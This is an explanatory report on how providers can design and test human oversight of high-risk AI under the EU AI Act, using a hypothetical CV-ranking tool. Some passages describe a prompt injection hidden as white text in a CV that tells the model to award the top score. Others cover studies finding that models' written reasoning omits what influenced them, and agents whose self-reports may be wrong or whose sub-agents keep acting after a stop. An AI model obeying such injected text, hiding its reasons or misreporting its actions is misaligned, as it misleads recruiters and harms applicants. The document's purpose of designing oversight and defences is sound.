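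A company that makes diagnostic software may already carry out usability engineering under medical-device law. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced guidance on how that law and the AI Act interact, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board adopted jointly. According to NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), high-risk medical AI must comply with both laws, and the requirements that the AI Act adds include human oversight.

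OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality management and technical documentation instead of keeping separate records, provided that they fully cover the requirements of both the AI Act and the medical device regulations. For example, the company could keep its evidence on overrides in the usability engineering file that IEC 62366-1 already requires.

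Existing usability tests may not show whether people can oversee an AI system. A test can show that a radiologist can open, read and reject the AI's finding without showing that she would recognise a wrong one. The 2007 edition of the standard, IEC's *Medical devices*, expressly excluded clinical decision-making. For a device that recommends a diagnosis, clinical decision-making is a large part of what Article 14 covers, so the manufacturer should add test cases in which the AI is wrong.

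The guidance dates from June 2025, before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. Manufacturers can still use its advice on combining documentation, but they should take the dates and the exact scope of their duties from the amended Act.

### Where the templates fit badly

Both fields deal mainly with physical harm. FDA's sample analyses rate the possible consequences of use errors as serious injury or death, and a wrongly rejected job application would hardly count on that scale. A hiring vendor needs its own scale, which could prioritize mistakes that deprive someone of a job, affect a protected group or are hard to undo.

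Some violations of rights, such as a lower selection rate for women, appear only in the totals, so testing 15 recruiters on 40 applications each won't reveal them. The vendor should write a separate scenario for the person at head office who monitors the totals, and test whether that person notices the gap and knows what to do.

Success can also be hard to define. A driver with a licence clearly shouldn't get 31 points because a page went missing, but experienced recruiters may disagree about what a Polish logistics diploma is worth. In such cases, the vendor could test what the recruiter does, such as whether she looks up the diploma, rather than whether she reaches the "right" verdict.

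The requirement to test the final design suits an infusion pump better than a model that changes every few months. FDA's advice on modified devices helps, because the manufacturer must consider indirect effects on users but can limit a new test to the tasks the change affects. After an update to the ranking tool, the vendor could plant any new kinds of error in a short test and leave out the controls that haven't changed. If it updates the tool every week, even a short test may take too long, which would be a reason to release updates less often.

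Aviation's template depends on qualified pilots who are trained on the equipment, whereas a supermarket recruiter's only training may be a 20-minute video. The FDA's approach transfers more easily because it also covers untrained users. If most users would receive little or no training, test participants receive none. A vendor that sells to small shops should therefore test the tool on people who have never seen it before.

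Short tests are also poor at showing whether people will keep checking a tool's results, which matters more for oversight than for most uses of a device. A recruiter in a two-hour test knows that somebody is watching her. She also has less reason to stop checking than someone who has seen the tool give good results for six months. A vendor could invite experienced customers, or repeat the test after several months of use.

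The medical standard covers a narrower range of behaviour than Article 14. It deals with correct use and use errors, and its process can identify abnormal use but does not assess or reduce the risks of it (IEC, 2015). FDA's definition limits abnormal use to behaviour that the design of the interface could not reasonably control. A vendor would therefore find it difficult to classify a recruiter's approval of 3,000 unread applications as abnormal use, because a locked button could have slowed her down. Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the vendor should include this recruiter in its scenarios, along with the ten-day deadline that led her to approve applications without reading them.

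## What changes when the system is built on a general-purpose model?

A vendor that controls its whole ranking tool can usually repair a fault it finds. It gives up part of that control if it builds the tool on a general-purpose model that another company develops and runs. The vendor's software then sends each application to a large language model with an instruction to score the applicant, and shows the recruiter the score. The recruiter still needs all five capabilities in Article 14(4), even if nobody at the vendor knows how the model arrives at a score.

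### Who is responsible?

The vendor must meet all of Article 14's requirements, because it is the tool's provider regardless of who built the underlying model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) likewise places final responsibility on the "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company that builds a model into its own system.

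A company can also become a provider without developing anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which this can happen to a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

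The last of these is easy to do with a chatbot. Suppose a store manager pastes 50 CVs into the supermarket chain's general office assistant and asks for a ranking. Schnurr (2026) writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably change its intended purpose and make the deployer the provider. The supermarket chain would then have to give the manager a tested override, a safe stop and an account of the assistant's weaknesses, and it has none of these.

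Under Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, it now includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

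### When is a chatbot itself high-risk?

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification would make it harder for the assistant's provider to stay out of the high-risk class. If the provider's documents and marketing present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs surely is for a chatbot that reads documents. Any limits on use would have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

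Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules. The description is fair, because the provider of an office assistant would have to design oversight for hiring, credit and every other listed use it had not excluded. Most providers would probably exclude those uses instead.

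A provider that did so consistently could keep its assistant out of the high-risk class and owe no cooperation under Article 25(2) to a chain that used the assistant for hiring anyway. The chain would then have to fulfil a provider's duties while knowing only what a customer knows about the assistant. The Commission could still address this gap in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25.

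### What the model's maker has to disclose

Our vendor buys access to a model rather than a finished assistant, so it relies mainly on two other rules. Article 53 sets out what makers of general-purpose models must document. It has applied since August 2025, whereas Article 14 does not yet apply. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

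According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model's maker must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information required, which is mostly what an engineer needs to connect the model.

| What our vendor might want to know | Does Annex XII require it? |
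|---|---|
| Which tasks the maker intended the model for | Yes |
| The longest text the model accepts | Yes |
| The type and origin of the training data | Yes, where applicable |
| The results of the maker's own evaluations | No |
| How often the model misjudges foreign diplomas | No |
| Whether the maker will change the model next month | No |

The maker must document its evaluation results, but it only has to give them to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. Article 53 doesn't give our vendor the same right to request them. The vendor can argue that Annex XII only sets a minimum and that it needs the results to understand the model's limitations. The maker can reply that its duty to inform the vendor doesn't override the protection of its trade secrets.

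Signatories of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to keeping documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on their models. Punzi and colleagues find that the code mostly follows the Act's own lists and so does not close the gap. The code is also voluntary, and following it brings no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

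The written agreement could fill the gap. Under Article 25(4), it must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies that this requirement covers. A useful agreement would give our vendor access for testing, a list of known failures and several months' notice of any change to the model. A small vendor may find it hard to get those terms from one of the world's largest technology companies. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so.

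Makers that publish a model's weights and other details under a free licence are exempt from the Annex XII documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. But the open-source exemption from written agreements does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act might therefore require the maker to have a written agreement with a vendor that only downloaded its model, and it is hard to see how that would work.

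Schnurr describes further complications. The vendor may rent the model through a cloud company and have no contract with its maker. An agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) may call a search engine while it runs. The search company may not know that it is supplying a hiring tool, so a written agreement with it is hard to imagine. Such services are often free to use but rarely open source, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover them.

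He also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk providers if the duty to share information is uncertain or excessive. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in that argument. The concern is still realistic, because a supplier can forbid hiring uses and lose only a small part of its revenue.

### What a bank's toolkit found

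Punzi and colleagues worked through these problems with software developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. They chose a hard case, in which a recruitment system uses another company's language model without further training. The model helps extract facts from CVs, compare them with the job description, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision.

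The team broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, on technical documentation, into 94 checklist items. For each one, it wrote questions that the compliance staff can put to the developers, 488 in all. About 40 concern Article 14. Several go beyond what a vendor of a conventional scoring tool would think to ask:

- Does a person step in after each critical stage, or only at the end?
- Can the overseer correct a fact that the system has extracted wrongly?
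- Does the system withhold its output when it is too uncertain?
- If the language model writes its own explanations, has the provider considered that they may be unreliable?
- After a malfunction stops the system, what happens to cases it has already processed?

The question about extracted facts could change our vendor's design. If the model misses a forklift licence at the first stage, the score, ranking and explanation will all repeat the mistake. A button to correct the licence information lets the tool rescore the applicant and reuse the right information later, while an override on the final screen corrects only one ranking.

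The toolkit also distinguishes between evidence available for any model and evidence that requires an open one. Developers can document their instructions to any model and remove items from a CV to see how the score changes. If the model is open, they can also look inside it to analyse which features influenced the result.

Intesa Sanpaolo's staff helped write the toolkit's questions, but applicants and civil society groups weren't involved. Nobody has yet tested whether the toolkit leads to better systems. Some questions are easy to answer without evidence. For example, a developer can just say "yes" when asked whether the interface supports effective oversight. The toolkit also sets no pass mark. Its main finding is that providers can answer many questions only with information that the model's maker holds, and that the Act only partly guarantees them access to it.

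### Failures that no list can cover

Like a conventional scoring model, a language model can give the wrong score. It can also invent a licence, confuse two employers, or treat text in an application as an instruction. An applicant could exploit that last weakness by adding a line in white text that tells the model to give the highest score. The recruiter wouldn't see the line when she opened the CV.

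The vendor can still measure how well its finished tool handles typical applications, including the error rate for foreign diplomas, without knowing how the model works internally. But it can't list every kind of failure, because the model accepts any text and can produce almost any answer. The vendor should therefore restrict both the inputs and the outputs. The tool could remove hidden text before passing the CV to the model, and accept only a number and a short list of facts in return. For each fact, ordinary software could check that the quoted passage appears in the CV. This would catch a licence the model had invented, but not one it had missed.

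### A different answer each time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application can score 74 points in the morning and 68 in the afternoon. This makes a cut-off risky. Suppose an applicant's scores average 72, with a standard deviation of 4, and the tool recommends rejecting everyone below 70. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the tool will recommend rejecting this applicant in about 31% of runs. Averaging five independent runs would reduce that to about 13%, at five times the cost.

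The variation also makes oversight harder. A recruiter who doubts a score may run the tool again and take a higher number as proof that the first was wrong, when both fall within the tool's normal variation. The vendor should show her the range of scores the tool gives the same application, or a broad band instead of a single score. The vendor also has to store every original output, since running the application again may not reproduce the score that led to a rejection.

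### Fluent text and the reasons it gives

A language model can explain a score of 31 in a well-written paragraph whether or not the score is right. The physician trials described earlier showed how readily people follow wrong advice from such models. A phrase such as "Limited relevant experience for this role" also gives the recruiter no fact to check in the CV.

Another problem is that the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the score. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

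Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and checked whether they consistently gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

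The same Claude model looks unreliable in one test and almost flawless in the other because the tests measure different things. A model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out what influenced it. The hint test is closer to our problem, since a foreign-sounding name in a CV could affect a score in the same way as the professor's remark, and the explanation might mention only experience.

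Newer models don't automatically solve this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The decline doesn't mean that explanations in a hiring tool worsened by the same amount, but a vendor shouldn't count on the next model to make stated reasons more trustworthy.

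The vendor can test what influences the score instead of asking the model. It could replace the Polish diploma with a German one, score each version 20 times and compare the averages. If the German diploma raises the average by 17 points, the diploma affects the score, regardless of the model's explanation. On the recruiter's screen, the vendor should label any paragraph from the model as a summary of the application, not as the reason for the score.

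### Updates that nobody announces

The vendor can warn recruiters about new errors when it updates its own model, but if the maker of a general-purpose model updates it under the same product name, the vendor may learn of the change from a customer's complaint. Article 53 requires the maker to keep its documentation up to date, but doesn't expressly require it to warn the vendor before a change.

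The best protection is a contract for a fixed version of the model with a known retirement date. The vendor could also rescore the same 200 test applications every night. If random variation normally changes the tool's recommendation for two or three of them, and one night it changes for 18, the model has probably changed, even if the tool's overall accuracy hasn't. The vendor can then hold rejections until it knows which applicants the change affects.

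Punzi and colleagues ask providers to log each call to an outside model, including the model's version and output. Without this record, nobody could later establish which rejections came from the changed version. They also say that replacing the underlying model, for example, may count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment. If the model's maker withdrew the old version, a vendor could face that assessment at a time the maker chose.

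### Agents that act in many steps

Suppose the vendor turns its ranking tool into an agent that reads applications, looks up diplomas, writes to applicants and books interviews. Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the agent gets all 20 right in only about 82% of cases. Schnurr adds that when several agents work together, they can behave in ways that none of them would alone, so testing each one separately isn't enough.

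The vendor can limit the damage by deciding what the agent may do and where a person must approve. For our tool, the permissions might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read applications for this vacancy | Allowed |
| Look up a diploma in an official register | Allowed |
| Search the web for the applicant's name | Blocked |
| Draft a message | Allowed |
| Send an invitation | The recruiter approves a list |
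| Send a rejection | The recruiter approves each one |
| Delete an application | Blocked |

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules. If the vendor only instructs the agent not to delete anything, the agent could still do so because of a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction in a CV. If the agent's account has no right to delete files, any attempt to delete them fails. The same software should keep the action log, because an agent's own report of what it did may be incomplete or wrong.

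The stop mechanism should be outside the model for the same reason. A typed request to stop is more text for the model to interpret. A reliable stop withdraws the agent's access to email, calendars and files, and cancels its scheduled tasks. It must do the same for any agents the first one has started, or they may keep sending messages. The recruiter then needs the log to see which half-finished tasks to complete or undo before the system is in a safe state.

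These controls create work for her. AESIA recommends that a person approve every action. Taken literally, that would mean 4,800 requests if the agent takes 12 actions for each of 400 applicants. At ten seconds each, she would spend more than 13 hours approving mostly harmless steps, such as opening a file, and would soon stop reading the requests.

With the rules in the table, she approves only the messages that leave the company. If the agent proposes 300 rejections, checking them at three minutes each still takes her 15 hours. The agent saves her the time of looking up diplomas, writing and scheduling, but she still has to read the applications. A vendor that advertises larger time savings is probably assuming that she will approve rejections without checking them.

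The approval screen can speed up her reading by putting the proposed action next to the evidence from the CV. It should not rely on the agent's summary of its work, because she would then be checking the agent using information it had selected.

### Can such a system comply?

One view is that a provider can meet Article 14 through how it designs the system around the model, because the Article applies to the system, not to the model inside it. The provider can test the finished tool, fix the version, restrict what the tool may do, and build the override and the stop itself, all without knowing the model maker's secrets. The kinds of evidence Punzi and colleagues list for closed models also suggest that a provider can learn a good deal about a model from the outside.

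The opposing view is that some uses can't comply at present. The strict reading described earlier, which requires operators to understand a high-risk system without added explanations, would rule out using today's large language models for hiring. A less strict argument relies on point (a). An overseer can't understand a system's limitations if the provider doesn't know them, and the provider may not know them if the model's maker withholds its test results and can change the model at any time.

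The first view is more convincing for a narrow tool. If our vendor uses a fixed version of the model, has tested it on the kinds of application the chain receives and sends nothing without the recruiter's approval, the vendor can give her each of the five capabilities. She won't know why the model prefers one phrase to another, but point (c) only requires that she can interpret the output correctly.

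The opposing view is stronger for an agent that searches the web for applicants, uses whatever model version is current and sends rejections by itself. The provider couldn't say what information would influence next week's scores, and the recruiter would see the rejections only after they had gone out. Restricting the agent would solve much of this but also remove most of what distinguishes it from the narrow tool. A provider that can't sell the agent with those restrictions should not sell it for hiring.

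## How can a provider show that oversight works?

A vendor that has restricted its ranking tool and built an override and a stop control still needs evidence that recruiters can oversee the tool. Authorities can demand this evidence, but no rule yet specifies how good it has to be.

### What goes in the file, and who reads it

Before the sale, the provider compiles technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 11, which covers this file. Under the new text, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the file must "demonstrate" that the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Several items concern oversight:

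- an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, including technical help with interpreting the output
- a basic description of the user interface
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the harmonised standards the provider has applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of its own solutions

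A vendor could complete the first item on paper, without testing anything, by explaining why recruiters need an override and stating that it has built one. The item on metrics is more demanding. Article 14 is one of the "other requirements", so the vendor should be able to name a measure of oversight and report a result. The list applies only "as applicable", which leaves some room for argument, but a file without any test of people would hardly show that they can oversee the tool effectively. Small and mid-sized companies may use a shorter, simpler form that the Commission has to design, but Article 14 still applies to them unchanged.

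Who assesses compliance before the sale depends on the system. It may be a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider, through "internal control" |
| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III | The provider, if it chooses to and has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
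| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The first two rows follow Article 43, as reprinted on the website Springlex. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities and needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

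Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Manufacturers effectively cannot use this option until the oversight standard is finished.

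Our vendor checks its own file and signs a declaration of conformity, and nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence before the tool goes on sale. A market surveillance authority may ask for the file later. If the same company made the tool and the model behind it, the AI Office is responsible for supervision. Its officials may inspect the premises, question staff, and order the company to give them access to the system and explain it.

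The supermarket chain isn't among the readers that Article 11 names, so if it wants to see the test results, it should ask for them before it signs the contract.

### Checklists or experiments?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can test whether overseers catch errors. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

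Their sample checklist covers whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors already work this way in other fields, and a small company can afford it. But a vendor could tick all three boxes even if its recruiters miss most errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, specifying the overseer's skills or maximum shift length in ever finer detail. And it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

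A provider can run an experiment to measure whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly, or to compare two designs. Langer and colleagues warn that experiments take money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. A provider might have to repeat the experiment after an update or a change of staff. It often takes several studies to reach reliable conclusions about a design question, such as which explanation helps most.

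They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. For our tool, it would make more sense to choose the method by the type of claim. An inspector with a checklist can establish that the stop control exists and preserves the queue. Even a clear pass on a checklist can't show whether recruiters notice a bad score, because that depends on how people behave.

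AESIA's oversight guide ends with a self-assessment questionnaire, and the bank toolkit from Punzi and colleagues is also a checklist. Both can help a provider find gaps, but they don't measure how often overseers miss the system's errors.

Both methods are harder to use when there is no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any design could pass, because a provider can always justify its choices in hindsight. A provider can guard against this by writing down its pass mark before it sees any results.

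### A test for the ranking tool

Suppose the vendor has already used small tests of the interface to remove confusing labels and hidden buttons. It now wants to know whether recruiters notice when the tool has missed a qualification. It finds 118 working recruiters at the kinds of company it hopes to sell to and splits them at random into two groups of 59.

Each recruiter gets two and a half hours to judge 50 applications, the usual three minutes each. The phone rings as it would at work. One group sees the tool's recommendations, and the other judges the same applications without them.

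The vendor plants one wrong recommendation in each set of 50, matching the 2% error rate it has measured for the tool. A higher rate would produce more data per hour but would also make recruiters more alert than they are in ordinary use. The vendor invents the applications, chooses clear-cut errors, such as an overlooked forklift licence, and varies their type and position.

The Omnibus also confirms that providers may test Annex III systems in real-world conditions before selling them, alone or with a prospective deployer, under a testing plan. A trial at the chain would show how recruiters cope with its deadlines and software. The provider should still keep planted errors away from real applicants.

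These results are invented:

| | Tool alone | Recruiters alone | Recruiters with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on the 59 applications with a planted error | 59 | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions on the other 2,891 applications | 0 | 171 | 29 |
| All wrong decisions | 59 (2.0%) | 177 (6.0%) | 47 (1.6%) |

Recruiters using the tool caught 41 of its 59 errors but changed 29 correct outputs to wrong ones. They still made fewer wrong decisions than the tool alone or recruiters alone, which is the strongest evidence the vendor could have for combining the two. The vendor could not have learned any of this from an override rate.

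In the comparison group, recruiters without the tool misjudged only six of the 59 applications, so the wrong recommendations probably misled roughly 12 recruiters who would otherwise have decided correctly. If the vendor had tested only recruiters with the tool, it might have blamed all 18 of their misses on difficult applications.

The vendor should measure time to intervene in a separate session, because a dramatic fault would reveal the purpose of the test. In that session, the tool starts rejecting everyone with a forklift licence halfway through a batch. The vendor measures the time from the first wrong rejection until the last message goes out. It should report the slow responses as well as the average. If the tool sends one rejection a minute and a recruiter takes 25 minutes to stop it, about 25 people get a wrongful rejection.

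The main test takes 295 hours of recruiters' time, which costs €14,750 at €50 an hour. Designing the test and analysing the results may cost more than that. Repeating it after every major update would be a noticeable expense for a small vendor, but a company with thousands of customers would have little reason to skip it because of the cost.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the vendor hopes to claim that recruiters miss fewer than 5% of such errors. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, each recruiter would catch her error with a probability of 0.95, and n recruiters would all catch theirs with a probability of 0.95^n. For the claim to hold at 95% confidence, such a lucky result must have a probability of no more than 5%:

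0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The vendor therefore needs 59 independent errors with no misses. If it allows one miss, it needs 93 errors, and if it allows two, it needs 124. It has to choose the number of errors beforehand, because a vendor that keeps adding recruiters until the figures look good will eventually pass by luck.

Our invented recruiters missed 31% of the errors, which is far from this target. With only 59 errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 20% to 43%. Real overseers may not do much better, judging by how often wrong advice misled clinicians in the knee-scan study.

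A good design can also fail the no-miss rule. If recruiters missed only 1% of errors, the chance that all 59 would catch theirs is 55%. A 5% limit isn't a legal threshold, so the vendor has to justify its own limit by the harm that a missed error would do.

The calculation assumes that each result is independent of the others, which is why every recruiter gets only one planted error. It would be cheaper to give six recruiters ten errors each, but a careful recruiter will tend to catch most of hers and a careless one will miss most of hers. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. With m errors per person, the effective sample size is roughly

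number of errors / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 60 errors provide about as much information as 16 independent ones (60/3.7). Even if nobody missed any, the vendor could claim only that the miss rate is below about 17%. At the extreme, if a single recruiter catches 59 errors out of 59, the vendor learns that she is careful but learns little about anyone else.

Similarly, if all 59 errors are missing pages, recruiters who catch them all haven't shown that they notice undervalued diplomas. A vendor that wants to make the 5% claim separately for three types of error needs 59 of each.

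Showing that one screen is better than another takes many more people. The vendor would need almost 300 recruiters per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%. Few vendors will test that many people, so Langer and colleagues have good reason to want standards that draw on combined results from many studies.

### What logs and monitoring add

Once the tool is in use, the vendor can collect far more evidence than any test provides. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 72*). The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 is one of these requirements, so the vendor must monitor human oversight as well as the accuracy of the tool's scores.

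The monitoring plan belongs in the technical documentation, so the vendor must decide before the sale what it will measure. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 14 applies to hiring tools. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*).

Much of the data comes from logs. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on the same subject, contains the technical foundations, and that prEN 18229-1 connects them to the AI Act. Neither standard was final as of June 2026.

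Under the draft, a system must be able to record events automatically so that people can:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially
- monitor the system after the sale
- monitor its operation as a deployer

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. An alert that nobody opens in our tool could therefore count as an event, which is useful because the neglect would otherwise go unrecorded.

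The provider must also decide how much of the system's history someone should be able to reconstruct. If the possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The chain must keep its logs for at least six months, but that may not be long enough. If it deleted them after six months, an applicant who discovered after eight months that he had lost a job because of a dropped page would find the record gone.

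The table of contents lists "natural persons involved in review" only for remote biometric identification. Other clauses may cover overseers more generally, but a vendor of hiring tools shouldn't wait to find out whether they do before recording when the recruiter opened an application, what the tool recommended, what she decided and how long she took to respond to an alert.

Planted errors can show whether a decision was right, which a log can't. If 100 recruiters each receive one invented application with a wrong score every month, the vendor has 1,200 results after a year. Because they come from only 100 people, these results are less informative than 1,200 independent ones, but they show whether recruiters are missing errors more often. The chain has to agree to the tests, and both companies should tell recruiters about them.

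The plan should also state what the vendor will do about bad results. For example, if recruiters miss more than 30% of planted errors in a quarter, the tool stops sending rejections until the vendor has changed the screen and tested it again.

### What if people can't do the job?

Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these three approaches calls for.

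He relies partly on studies of automation bias and harmful overrides, and partly on an old paradox of automation. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction.

He also concludes from this that oversight rules make matters worse, because they make flawed systems seem legitimate. The promise of a human check reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the people who chose the system can blame the person who operated it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

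Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for offering the phrase "human in the loop" as reassurance. They want to know who is involved, what that person can see, when she can intervene and whether it makes any difference.

Green was writing about governments and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. But his objection also applies to our vendor, because a company that assesses its own product could easily cite the recruiter's presence as proof that the product is safe.

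One reply is to test the arrangement before anyone relies on it, which Green himself recommends. He would start with laypeople in a laboratory, continue with practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. He would place the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. Whether people can oversee a tool is a factual question, and the answer varies. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes, as Green acknowledges, while most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made things worse. Our vendor's hypothetical results would support oversight of its tool, although the 12 misled recruiters would still need attention.

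If the test goes badly, the vendor can change the task, for instance by asking the recruiter to check a fact in the CV instead of judging a score. Green sees promise in offering people information instead of a specific recommendation, or having them decide before they see the algorithm's advice. He also suggests dividing the work according to the type of decision and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could apply fixed rules with little human involvement, but people should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs individual judgement.

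The remaining option is to withdraw the system. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides because nobody trusts it, its owners should improve it or stop using it. Our vendor should likewise withdraw its tool if recruiters who use it make more harmful mistakes than recruiters who don't, and a redesign doesn't help. The Act doesn't spell out this comparison, but a vendor with that result on file would find it hard to sign the declaration of conformity in good faith.

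These replies are a stronger answer to the claim that oversight can't work than to the claim about legitimacy. Green points out that catching every error wouldn't justify a system that is unjust even when it works as intended. Suppose our tool ranked applicants by how closely they resembled past employees, and the chain had mostly hired men. Recruiters could catch every missed licence and the ranking would still favour men. A good test result might even make the tool harder to criticise. So besides showing that oversight works, the vendor has to justify what the tool measures.

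### What no test before the sale can show

A vendor can plant only the errors it has thought of, and it may never see a rare error. If a fault affects one application in 100,000, it has about a 3% chance of appearing among 2,950 applications.

The results also depend on the test conditions. Our recruiters had three minutes per application. If the chain allows only 90 seconds, the miss rate from the test no longer applies. The vendor should state the tested pace in the instructions for use, so that the chain knows when its recruiters are working faster than those in the test.

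A test before the sale also can't show how recruiters will behave after a year of good results, or after an update the vendor hasn't written yet.

Pressure from an employer is especially hard to simulate. A test participant who stops the tool loses nothing if it turns out to be working properly. At the chain, the same decision could leave a store without staff on a Saturday, and the employee who made it would have to explain it to her manager.
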